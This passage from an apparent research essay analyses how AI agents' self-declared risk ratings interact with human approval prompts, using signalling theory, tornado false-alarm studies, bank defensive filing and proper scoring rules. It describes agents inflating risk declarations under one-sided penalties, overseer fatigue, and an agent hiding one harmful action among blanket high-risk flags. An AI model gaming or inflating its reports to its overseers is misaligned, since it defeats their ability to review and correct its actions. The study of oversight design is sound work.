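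If the scale has no upper end, every true value gets its own inflated message. Investors who know how analysts inflate their messages can work out the true value exactly, but those who take the messages literally are fooled. Kartik and colleagues use this to argue for rules that separate a bank's research from its dealmaking, since the rules protect credulous investors without hurting sophisticated ones.

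The default confirmation policy in OpenHands takes the agent's risk ratings at face value. It pauses at HIGH no matter how often the agent has declared HIGH before. If an agent inflates its ratings but still rates riskier actions higher, an overseer can correct for the inflation, but a fixed rule won't unless someone adjusts it.

Risk declarations do have an upper end, and Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, worked out what difference that makes. To stand apart from slightly lower risks, each risk has to claim a little more than the truth, and the claims run out before the risks do. In the equilibria Kartik studies, the receiver can still decode low values, while all values above some cutoff go with the highest claim. (If the language is rich enough, the sender may still divide that top group into a few coarse parts, as with cheap talk.)

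The earlier example shows how much the cost matters. Keep the agent's bias *b* of 0.1, and suppose that it also loses *k* times the square of its exaggeration. If *t* is the true risk and *ρ*(*t*) the declared one, Kartik's condition for the readable part of the scale becomes

$$\rho'(t) = \frac{b}{k\,(\rho(t) - t)}$$

Starting from an honest report at zero risk, the exaggeration grows until it is close to *b*/*k*. At that size the slope is 1, so the declaration rises in step with the truth and stays a fixed distance above it. With a single message at the top of the scale, the results are:

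| Cost of exaggerating (*k*) | A true risk of 30% is declared as | True risks all declared as 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | above 98% |
| 1 | 40% | above 86% |
| 0.25 | 61% | above 62% |

Even in the last row, the overseer can work out the true risk over most of the scale. But an honest agent would do badly. In the middle row, the overseer would take an honest 30% for an exaggerated 20%, so the agent has to inflate its reports to be understood correctly. The pooling also happens among the riskiest actions, the ones an overseer most needs to get right. This matters mainly when the overseer can't review all of those actions.

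Some penalties on reports don't have this effect. Kartik shows that a high enough penalty for lying lets readers infer at least some true values from the reports, provided that the claim with the lowest penalty isn't the same for every sender. A one-sided penalty based on outcomes fails that condition, because reporting 100% minimizes the penalty whatever the true risk. Increasing the penalty only strengthens the incentive to report higher risks.

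Penalizing exaggeration may also help when warnings come from agents with different incentives. Most of these models assume the receiver knows how much the sender gains from being believed, but *Truth and Deception* (2026) includes an extension in which the receiver doesn't know. In that extension, a penalty for lying reduces the noise that the hidden gain adds to the messages, and sometimes both sides prefer having the penalty.

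These results describe equilibria, in which each side has already learned how the other behaves. A newly trained language model and an overseer with a week of logs may be far from equilibrium. The theory is therefore better for identifying which reports can stay informative once both sides have adjusted than for predicting how an agent will report next month.

### Discounting and tiring

An overseer that receives many false alarms may stop responding to them for either of two reasons. It may discount the warnings, giving them less weight because warnings of that kind have seldom come true. It may also tire, paying less attention because there have been so many warnings, however accurate they were.

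Discounting warnings can be rational. Suppose one harm is as bad as 30 reviews, so a review is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds about 3.3%. With honest reports, 18% of the high declarations in the running example precede harm, so the overseer should review them all. If the agent declares everything high, the figure falls to 2.7%, and the overseer should review nothing, even if it has time.

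Tornado warnings are the best-studied case. The share of warnings that no tornado follows, called the false-alarm ratio, is about 75% in the United States. This is close to the honest agent's record, in which 82 of 100 high declarations come to nothing. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different ratios, using casualties from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, a ratio one standard deviation higher went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, a difference about as large as the effect of how early a warning comes. They concluded that the weather service couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes.

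In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of the event, what they had done when they heard the warning, which casualty figures don't show. Respondents in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. A false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with an estimated 18% lower odds of acting. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about this result. Oddly, people had very little idea how many false alarms their county had. Almost two thirds put the frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, though the true ratio in most areas was over 50%. If they were discounting warnings, they weren't basing that on a false alarm rate they could report.

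Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. They surveyed 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states and matched the answers to county records. The actual share of a county's warnings that were false alarms averaged about 87%, and it didn't predict whether people had taken protective action. Respondents guessed 39% on average, and those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have acted. Perhaps people who take warnings seriously are also more likely to notice when nothing happens.

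These results are hard to choose between. Lim and colleagues had about five times as many respondents as Trainor's team, but their respondents may have been recalling tornadoes from long before the survey. The casualty data don't depend on memory, but areas with many false alarms may differ from other areas in ways that a regression misses. A modest effect seems likely to me, but only because two of the three designs point to it.

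The evidence also applies only to discounting. The average county in the southeastern surveys had about 12 or 13 warnings in five years, or two or three a year, which is too few for people to tire of them.

### Experiments with repeated advice

In the laboratory, experimenters can control how often a warning is wrong. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. The experimenters varied how readily a decision aid recommended salting.

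The most cautious version of the advice recommended salt on 56 of 60 nights, which is close to declaring "high" every time. Participants who got this advice did no better than those who got none, with an expected cost of about $1,084 a night in both groups. Following the advice would have lowered the cost to about $963, so participants discounted it more than they should have.

Making the aid slightly less cautious did not significantly affect compliance or decision quality, but adding the chance of frost to the advice improved both. The false-alarm ratios in this experiment ranged only from 53% to 68%, so it is weak evidence about what would happen at 97%.

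Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had 240 students play 100 rounds of a similar game. Each round, a player could pay a fixed cost for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Some players saw the probability of the loss, some a recommendation, some both and some neither. In some rounds, the forecast called for a different choice from the one a player would sensibly make without it. When the cost of protection was high, players made the right choice in these rounds 88% of the time if they saw the probability, but 62% of the time if they saw only a recommendation.

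Each wrong forecast made players less willing to depart from their default the next time, and the effect was stronger for bare recommendations. Tiredness doesn't explain this, because for a given number of wrong forecasts, players followed bare recommendations more often as the rounds went on. The discounting also wasn't fully rational, because the instructions had told players that following the advice would earn the most on average, and the advice was as good in the last round as in the first. A second study explained to players how the recommendations were worked out, and found little evidence that this could replace showing the probability.

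Players who stopped trusting a forecast acted as they would have without it. For someone supervising a coding agent, that usually means clicking "approve". Stated probabilities might preserve trust through a run of false alarms better than a HIGH label. But the probabilities in both experiments were informative, unlike a declaration of 100% for every action.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

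Permission prompts come far more often than tornado warnings, so they are a better place to look for signs of fatigue. Users now approve 97% of Claude Code prompts, up from the earlier figure of 93%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

The approval rate alone can't show that people have stopped paying attention. In the running example, 97.3% of actions are harmless, so a perfect reviewer who saw every action would approve 97.3%. The share of dangerous actions that people stop is a better measure. Anthropic tested this, and Hyrax, a software vendor's blog, relays the figures. Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

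That decline looks like fatigue, though some of it could be discounting, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has reason to expect that the next one is harmless too. In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they haven't stopped reading altogether. They seem to save their attention for decisions that look important. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, gives pressure to deliver as another reason for repeated approval and warns against mistaking such approval for growing trust.

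Prompts that explain little add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Users' review of actions was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often automatic approval works without incident.

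People who turn off approval prompts can still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have found that they learn more from watching the work than from answering prompts about it.

Because overseers tire, blanket warnings can do damage even when there is no fixed limit on reviews. As a rough illustration, suppose a person blocks 17% of the harmful actions among the first 50 prompts of a session and 5% after that. If the agent declares only the 100 riskier actions high, the person sees 18 expected harms and stops about 2.0 of them. If the agent declares all 1,000 high, the person sees all 27 and stops about 1.5, after answering ten times as many prompts.

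## What happened when banks were fined only for missed reports

American banks have worked under a one-sided penalty since 1996. A bank that suspects a customer of money laundering (moving money to hide its criminal origin or to pay for a crime) must send the government a suspicious activity report. Regulators can fine a bank, sometimes tens of millions of dollars, if it stays silent and prosecutors later uncover laundering, but they don't fine it for reporting an innocent customer. Officially, they fine the bank for poor detection procedures, but they judge those procedures by what the bank missed.

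The law leaves "suspicious" vague on purpose. Banks already report every cash transaction above $10,000, and launderers responded to that fixed threshold by splitting their deposits. A vague rule is harder to evade, but it also leaves a bank unsure which unreported transactions a regulator will later hold against it.

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models banks that are fined only for missed reports. It predicts that high enough fines will lead banks to report so much that the reports are no longer useful.

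### A bank, a noisy signal and a fine

The model covers a single transaction, which is laundering with probability *α*, the base rate. The bank can pay a monitoring cost *m* to examine it and get a signal, "high" or "low", that is right with probability *δ*, between a half and one. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which costs *c*. A bank that hasn't examined the transaction can't report it, because the form requires details.

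The government learns whether the bank reported a transaction, but not how strong the bank's suspicion was. It then chooses how much effort to put into investigating, which can differ between reported and unreported transactions. The effort *I* is the probability that the government discovers the truth, and the cost of investigating rises with the square of *I*. If the government discovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank *F*.

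In the running example, 2.7% of transactions are laundering, and here the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 transactions, the signal is high for 122 on average, of which 24 are laundering, and low for 878, of which about 3 are. The chance of laundering is therefore 20% when the signal is high and 0.3% when it is low. Suppose examining a transaction costs the bank $10 and filing a report costs $100.

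The government does best when the effort it puts into investigating a transaction is proportional to the chance of laundering. If the effort is twice that chance, a transaction with a 20% chance of laundering gets 40% effort, and one with a 0.3% chance gets 0.6%. If reports carry no information, the government investigates every transaction with 5.4% effort.

The bank's behavior then depends on the fine:

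| Fine for unreported laundering | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 | Cases prosecuted, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to about $17,000 | examines nothing, reports nothing | 0 | 1.5 |
| about $148,000 to $5.3 million | examines everything, reports high signals | 122 | 9.7 |
| above $5.3 million | examines everything, reports everything | 1,000 | 1.5 |

When the fine is low, the bank would rather risk it than pay for monitoring. At mid-range fines, monitoring pays for itself because the bank can use it to decide which transactions are worth a $100 report.

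Transactions that look clean set the upper limit on the fine. Each has a 0.3% chance of being laundering, and if it is, the government has a 0.6% chance of finding out. A bank that doesn't report such a transaction is therefore fined about once in 53,000 times. If the fine is more than 53,000 times the cost of a report, the bank reports clean-looking transactions too. This is the false-alarm threshold from the earlier discussion of free over-declaration, and here only the cost of paperwork discourages false alarms.

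For fines between $17,000 and $148,000, the model has no stable outcome in which the bank and the government each keep to a single strategy. When the bank reports nothing, the government investigates every transaction with 5.4% effort, which is enough for a fine in this range to make monitoring worthwhile. But once the bank reports properly, the government cuts its effort on unreported transactions to 0.6%, and the same fine is too small to keep the bank monitoring.

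The first and last rows produce the same number of prosecutions because a report on every transaction doesn't help the government choose which ones to investigate. In all three rows, it discovers the truth about 54 of the 1,000 transactions on average, but it can concentrate on the suspicious ones only in the middle row. Reporting everything is worse than reporting nothing, since the bank spends $110,000 on monitoring and paperwork without producing any more prosecutions.

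### When no fine works

The middle range exists only if the smallest fine that makes the bank monitor is below the smallest fine that makes it report everything. Takáts shows that this requires

$$m \le c\,\frac{(1-\alpha)(2\delta-1)}{1-\delta}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is about $778, so the $10 cost of monitoring is well below the limit. If software cuts the cost of filing a report to $1, the limit falls to $7.78, which is less than the cost of monitoring. No fine works then, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor its transactions also makes it report all of them.

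A poor signal has a similar effect. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, monitoring can cost no more than about half as much as a report. Low signals then leave the bank with a lot of doubt, so it has more reason to report those transactions as well.

Takáts proposes lower fines when the condition holds and the existing fine is above the range. When the condition fails, lower fines can't produce useful reports, but a reporting fee can, because it raises *c*. With the $1 report, a 29-cent fee would be enough. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, because each extra report would still cost the bank that files it. He also suggests a safe harbor, a period in which regulators promise not to fine banks with a good reporting record.

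His oddest result is that the fine should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. If the harm doubles, the government in the example investigates twice as hard, so a missed case is twice as likely to be discovered. The highest workable fine then drops from $5.3 million to about $2.6 million. If a legislature instead raises the fine because the threat is more serious, banks may start reporting everything at the time when good reports matter most.

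### American filings and defensive filing

Takáts compared the model with American figures from 1996 to 2004. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, fined institutions $0.1 million in 2002 and $35 million in 2004 for failing to file them. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering stayed roughly level.

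The pattern fits, but these are national totals over less than a decade, and other things changed after the attacks of September 2001. The counts include only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so they omit cases in which a report helped convict someone of a worse crime.

FinCEN's 2005 warning is better evidence of the banks' motives. The agency said institutions increasingly believed they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". Regulators call this defensive filing. FinCEN was guessing at what banks believed, but it also had to deal with the results.

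The number of reports has kept growing, but more slowly. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, institutions of all kinds filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025. FinCEN also imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties that year, in three cases. The totals alone can't show how many reports were defensive, because fraud and the number of payments may have grown too.

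Whether anyone uses the reports is more telling. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of new investigations by the criminal division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, began with a filing under the bank secrecy law. Nearly nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report, and most of the rest with a report of a large cash transaction. But in 88.6% of the division's new investigations, the main subject appeared in at least one such filing. Investigators seem to find most of these reports after identifying a suspect some other way.

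About 1,400 users of FinCEN's search tool answered a survey, and 91% found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, while 86% had found it useful for opening a new investigation or examination. FinCEN cautions that response rates were below 80% and that it did not check whether the people who didn't answer had different views. The survey also included only people who use the database, and they are likely to be the ones who find it useful.

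These figures suggest that the model leaves out the use of reports as a searchable archive. Government users searched the data more than 63.9 million times in the year. A user who searches for a suspect's name already has a suspect, so even a large number of needless reports about other people does little harm. Takáts's argument applies to reports used as alarms, which have to direct an investigator's attention. The same reports could be very useful as an archive even if banks filed many of them defensively.

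### What Italian inspections changed

National totals mix the effect of penalties with everything else that changed. Comparing inspected banks with uninspected ones is a better, though still imperfect, test. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) makes this comparison for 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013. Regulators inspected 325 of them, and 192 inspections led to disciplinary action, from a letter of reprimand to a fine.

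After an inspection, banks filed about 18% more reports than comparable uninspected banks. Nearly all of the effect came from inspections that ended in disciplinary action. We would expect a one-sided penalty to increase the number of reports, but if the banks were crying wolf, the extra reports should also be poor.

The extra reports weren't of lower quality, on average. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, rates each one for risk from 0 to 5, using an algorithm and its analysts' judgment. Reports with low and high ratings both increased, and the share with high ratings didn't change significantly. The published version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (2024), adds data on what investigators did with the reports. The increase included reports that mattered to investigators, and there was some evidence that banks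 had become better at screening as well as trying harder.

This is good evidence against the idea that any extra pressure on banks produces junk reports. It doesn't refute Takáts, whose model also predicts that pressure improves reporting until the fine passes the upper limit. Inspectors took action against banks where they found poor compliance, so these banks may have been reporting too little beforehand. Italian banks were also far from reporting everything, as they filed about 113,000 reports in the two years, roughly one for every 5,000 transactions of €15,000 or more.

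A less noticed result is closer to the problem of self-declared risk. Italian banks have to grade the risk of each report they file from 1 to 5. After an inspection, the number of reports that banks graded as high-risk rose by 17%, while the number they graded as low-risk rose by only 7%. But the agency's own ratings of these banks' reports showed no clear change in the mix of high and low risk.

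Gara and colleagues offer two explanations. Banks may have invested in better checks and sincerely believed they were finding riskier transactions, or they may have wanted to look more diligent. The data don't show which is correct. Even before allowing for inspections, banks graded about 65% of their reports as high-risk, while the agency gave a high rating to about 50%. So the reports could remain useful while their grades rose, and an overseer who relied only on the grades would have been misled about the change.

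Italian figures from a few years earlier look more like crying wolf. In 2009, Italy gave banks more discretion over what to report, partly in the hope of reducing needless reports. Reports rose relative to the volume of banking, and banks seem to have required less evidence before filing. The agency dismissed a larger proportion of the laundering reports it analyzed in 2009 and 2010, while a backlog built up. That proportion then fell sharply, but the agency had installed a new computer system for processing reports, so the drop may reflect changes in its screening more than changes in what banks reported.

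### The Dutch exception

In 2005 the Netherlands also gave banks more discretion, and the number of reports there fell. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, count 50,631 reports of unusual transactions in 2005 and 25,093 in 2007, excluding the very large number from money-transfer offices. Reports from American banks and similar institutions, by contrast, rose from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007.

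The Dutch reports also look fairly good. The country's financial intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' reports in 2007 to be suspicious. The number of reports fell partly because the 2005 rules also raised the threshold for mandatory reporting of certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000. But 94% of bank reports relied on the bank's own judgment, so the higher threshold can't explain the whole fall.

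Unger and van Waarden attribute the difference to legal culture. American regulators and courts relied on heavy penalties and litigation, while Dutch ones preferred to persuade and educate. In Takáts's terms, Dutch banks faced a lower expected fine for an honest mistake. They also had to report what was unusual and the Dutch agency decided what was suspicious, whereas American banks had to make that second judgment themselves.

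The exception ended after 2017, when Dutch institutions reported hundreds of thousands of transactions solely because they involved countries on a European Union blacklist. Couvée reports in *Dutch FIU Overwhelmed by Blanket Reporting of Funds Tied to High-Risk Nations* that fewer than 1% of these extra reports contained potential evidence of crime, and that the volume overwhelmed the agency's analysts. A fixed rule caused this over-reporting, not fear of fines, but it is still a useful example of how blanket reporting affects the people who receive it.

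Bank reports then rose from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Anti-money laundering checks* (2026). Banks estimated their compliance costs at about €1.6 billion in 2024. The auditors couldn't establish whether the extra checks helped to catch launderers. The intelligence unit doesn't check the quality of reports, the central bank's supervisors don't consider it, and nobody knows how many reports relate to actual laundering.

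This makes it impossible to tell from the Dutch numbers whether banks are detecting more crime or protecting themselves. It also shows how a one-sided penalty can stay in place for a long time without anyone learning whether it works, because regulators can count reports easily but judging them takes time.

Much of the harm from false alarms falls on customers. Former politicians, mosques and migrant churches told the auditors about intrusive checks, closed accounts and transfers they couldn't make. Of the reports the auditors examined, 61.8% concerned people with foreign-sounding surnames, which might reflect discrimination but doesn't prove it. A fine for missed reports gives a bank no reason to consider the harm to customers.

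### Attempts to reduce needless reports

In October 2025, FinCEN and the US federal banking agencies tried to reduce the pressure on banks to file suspicious activity reports. They issued guidance clarifying that, under existing law, a transaction close to the $10,000 limit isn't enough by itself to require a report, and that banks don't have to document a decision not to file. The second point matters because if a bank writes a justification each time it doesn't file, not filing takes work too, and filing becomes the easy option.

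In April 2026, FinCEN and three banking agencies proposed a new rule on banks' anti-money-laundering programs, and the Federal Reserve proposed a matching one in July. Banks would direct their resources to higher-risk customers and activities. Under the Federal Reserve's version, supervisors would focus more on "significant or systemic" failures than on isolated or technical ones. The law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), still described both rules as proposals on October 26, 2026.

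If supervisors kept to that approach, a bank that missed one launderer despite a sound program would have less to fear. That is close to Takáts's advice to lower the fine. But penalties for serious failures remain large. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, the largest penalty it has imposed on a securities broker. A cautious compliance officer may not be confident that supervisors would judge a failure to be isolated rather than systemic.

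None of these measures puts a price on a needless report. They reduce the pressure to file but leave over-reporting as the safer mistake.

### From banks to AI agents

An agent under a one-sided penalty is in much the same position as Takáts's bank. It has private but imperfect information, sends a short report, and is penalized only when it stays silent about something harmful. Its overseer also has too little time to investigate everything. The main difference is the cost of reporting, which keeps the bank honest in the model.

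FinCEN estimated that a compliance officer needed between half an hour and three hours to complete a suspicious activity report, whereas an agent only has to write HIGH in a field. If doing so is no burden to the agent, the filing cost *c* is zero. The condition above then fails for any positive monitoring cost, and an agent that has monitored does better to report everything if the expected penalty is at all positive. A delay or refusal after a HIGH declaration can replace the filing cost, but only if it counts against the agent.

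An agent also has a shortcut that the bank lacks. Takáts's bank must examine a transaction before it can report it, so even a bank that reports everything pays for monitoring. An agent can declare "high" without checking anything. Adding that option to the model tightens the condition to

$$m \le c\,(1-\alpha)(2\delta-1)$$

With a 90% accurate signal, the most that monitoring can cost is a tenth of what it was before. In the example with the $100 report, it drops from $778 to about $78. With the $1 report and $10 monitoring, the fee needed to restore honest reporting rises from 29 cents to almost $12. The banks' record may therefore understate how strongly a one-sided penalty would push agents towards blanket warnings, because paperwork and monitoring costs both slowed banks down.

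Missed harms are also easier to discover in some of an agent's work. A deleted database tends to get noticed, while successful laundering leaves no obvious victim, and in the example the government finds only 0.6% of unreported cases. If every missed case were discovered, a penalty above about $32,500 would make the bank report everything, compared with $5.3 million at the 0.6% discovery rate. The smallest useful penalty would fall in the same proportion, so a designer could still find a workable penalty, but one taken from a setting where harm stays hidden would be far too high.

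Reputation gives banks reasons both to report and to hold back. A bank that reports or questions its customers may lose them, which discourages needless reports, while a bank that appears in a laundering scandal loses much more. An AI agent has no customers of its own, but the company that sells it may change the model or the prompt if users complain about constant warnings. This discourages over-declaration, but it works slowly and on the developer, and the training reward may not reflect it at all.

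Legal liability has no close equivalent in model training either. An Italian bank that fails to report can face criminal charges as well as a fine, and a compliance officer may file a doubtful report just to protect their career. Takáts leaves out this fear by assuming the bank cares only about average costs. A language model in training responds to rewards, and nothing guarantees that it will be as cautious as a frightened employee. But training can apply a small penalty thousands of times, while most banks never receive a large fine, so a model has far more chances to learn what the rule rewards.

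Unger and van Waarden raise the more worrying possibility that a bank could protect a profitable client by hiding the client's transactions among a mass of reports about other people, while technically complying. The banking record contains no evidence that this is common, but an agent could conceal one harmful action in the same way, by declaring every action high-risk. An overseer who sees only high declarations cannot distinguish such concealment from ordinary caution.

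Finally, timing makes pooled reports more damaging for agents than for banks. A bank's report can sit in a database until an investigator with another lead searches for the name. An agent's declaration can also help someone reconstruct an accident afterwards, but its main purpose is to help the overseer decide whether to stop an action before it happens.

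## Scoring rules that reward an honest estimate

Takáts's bank can only file a report or stay silent. An agent can state a probability, and an overseer who later learns what happened can compare the two. A scoring rule is a formula for doing this. It turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. (Some authors write it as a reward, which only changes the sign.)

A scoring rule is proper if an agent can't lower its expected penalty by reporting something other than its true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report raises the expected penalty. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, a dishonest report may have the same expected penalty as an honest one.

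These definitions assume that the overseer eventually learns whether each action did harm, and that the agent cares only about its score. Neither is guaranteed. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that a scoring rule stops being strictly proper when the agent has a stake in getting approval, so the results below apply only to declarations that don't decide whether the agent may act.

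### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability *r* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't. An agent that reports 10% gets a penalty of 0.81 if harm follows and 0.01 if it doesn't. If the true risk is *p*, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The squared term is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so only the honest report gets the best expected score. This makes the Brier score strictly proper.

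The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system", which meant predicting whatever would score well instead of what they expected. His example has ten rain forecasts, and it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19, while stating 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (His version also counts the error in the probability of no rain, so it is twice the one used here.)

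The logarithmic score is the main alternative. Its penalty is −ln *r* if harm follows and −ln(1 − *r*) if it doesn't, so it depends on the probability the agent gave to what happened. The expected penalty has zero slope only where *p*/*r* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which means *r* = *p*. It curves upward everywhere, so that point is the minimum, and this score is strictly proper too.

For the 1,000 actions in the running example, the expected totals are:

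| What the agent reports | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| the true risks of 1%, 10% and 50% | 21.1 | 90.3 |
| the base rate of 2.7% for every action | 26.3 | 124.2 |
| inflated risks of 20%, 60% and 90% | 76.8 | 307.4 |
| 50% for every action | 250 | 693.1 |
| 100% for every action | 973 | infinite |

Honest reporting gives a total penalty of 21.1, the same as under the one-sided penalty of 1 per unit of shortfall. Reporting 100% every time reduced the one-sided penalty to zero, but under this rule it increases the penalty to 973.

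The agent that reports 20%, 60% and 90% scores worse than one that always reports the base rate, because the Brier score uses each number as stated. Yet the first agent's reports are far more useful for choosing which actions to review. An overseer who wants to know whether an agent can tell dangerous actions from routine ones should recalibrate its reports before scoring them. But if the score is meant to train the agent, the designer wants the heavier penalty for inflated numbers.

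A strictly proper score also gives the agent a reason to gather information. Suppose it is about to delete a folder with a 10% risk of harm, and it could first check for a backup. It has an 80% chance of finding one, which would make the deletion safe; otherwise the risk is 50%. Checking lowers the best expected Brier penalty from 0.09 to 0.05, so it is worthwhile if the agent loses less than 0.04 by doing it. If the agent could declare 100% without penalty, checking would not improve its score.

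### Why false alarms can't be free

If the overseer compares reports with outcomes, the one-sided penalty isn't a proper scoring rule, because a report of 100% minimizes the expected penalty for any risk above zero.

A different formula for the shortfall wouldn't help. Let *M*(*r*) be the penalty when harm follows a report of *r*, and *F*(*r*) the penalty when it doesn't. For an honest report to be best, a small change away from it must not lower the expected penalty, so at *r* = *p*

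$$p\,M'(p) + (1-p)\,F'(p) = 0$$

A proper rule can't penalize under-declaring without also penalizing over-declaring. If over-declaring carries no penalty, *F* is the same for every report and *F*′ is zero. Then *M*′ must also be zero, so under-declaring carries no penalty either. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, express this link with a single weight function that sets both penalties.

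The penalty for false alarms can be very small, though. At a true risk of 1%, raising the report slightly must reduce the penalty after a harm by 99 times as much as it increases the penalty after a harmless action. At a true risk of 10%, the reduction must be 9 times the increase. Even the Brier score, which looks symmetric, gives a report of 1% a penalty of 0.98 if harm follows and 0.0001 if it doesn't.

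Buja and colleagues show that among penalties that raise the error to a fixed power, only the square is proper. If a designer cubed the error to penalize large errors more heavily, the best report for a 10% risk would be 25%.

Weather services have used measures with the same flaw as the one-sided penalty. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) describe one in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*. A study of the German Weather Service's short-range warnings relied on this measure, though its inventors had pointed out that the best strategy under it is "always forecast the event". Measuring only the share of events that a service warned about creates the same problem.

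Adding a limit on false alarms can make a forecaster's incentive to warn depend on the date as well as the danger. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology set two yearly targets for its fire weather warnings in each region. Forecasters were to warn of at least 70% of events, and false alarms were to make up no more than 40% of warnings. As Taggart and colleagues point out, a forecaster who was comfortably above the first target late in the year but was missing the second would do best to warn only when nearly certain. A proper score avoids this problem because it sets the penalty for each forecast in advance.

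### When misses are worse than false alarms

A proper score can penalize false alarms and still reflect that a deleted database is much worse than a needless review.

The ratio of the loss from a miss to the loss from a false alarm sets the threshold above which an overseer should review an action. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%. Scaling the two losses to add up to 1 makes thresholds comparable. At a threshold of *c*, the loss is then *c* for a false alarm and 1 − *c* for a miss.

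*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) connected these yes-or-no decisions with scoring rules. Apart from some technical conditions, every proper score is a weighted sum of the losses at every threshold, and any nonnegative weights give a proper score. The score is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds, however narrow, has some weight, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) state in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

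The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2. If an agent reports 10% and no harm follows, every overseer with a threshold below 10% had a false alarm, and the penalty is

$$\int_0^{0.1} 2c\,dc = 0.01$$

If harm follows, every overseer with a threshold above 10% missed it, and integrating 2(1 − *c*) from 0.1 to 1 gives 0.81. The logarithmic score uses a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out. The score therefore gives more weight to decisions where one error is far worse than the other.

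Designers can put the asymmetry in these weights. Suppose the overseer only decides whether to review, and a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. All the weight then goes on the 5% threshold. Counting each false alarm as 1, the expected totals are:

| Actions flagged | Misses | False alarms | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27 | 0 | 513 |
| 20 dangerous | 17 | 10 | 333 |
| 100 dangerous and doubtful | 9 | 82 | 253 |
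| all 1,000 | 0 | 973 | 973 |

The agent does best to flag 100 actions, and it expects 18% of them to do harm. This average is well above the 5% threshold because the threshold applies to the least risky action worth flagging.

This score is proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that a single-threshold score can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold. An agent could report 90% for all 100 flagged actions without extra penalty. If the overseer now had time for only 20 reviews, they would have no way to choose which actions to review.

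To reward exact probabilities again, the designer can spread the weight around 5%. Buja and colleagues call this tailoring, and they suggest a family of curves for it. One of the simplest gives threshold *c* a weight of 20(1 − *c*)¹⁸, which averages out at 5%. When harm follows a report of *r*, the penalty is (1 − *r*)²⁰. The penalty after a harmless action comes from the same weights:

| Report | Penalty if harm follows | Penalty if no harm follows |
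|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.818 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.122 | 0.032 |
| 50% | almost 0 | 0.053 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.053 |

The worst possible miss has exactly 19 times the penalty of the worst possible false alarm, but honest reporting is still the only strategy that minimizes the expected penalty. Over the 1,000 actions, honest reports have an expected total penalty of 12.0, compared with 20.8 for always stating the base rate and 51.2 for always stating 100%.

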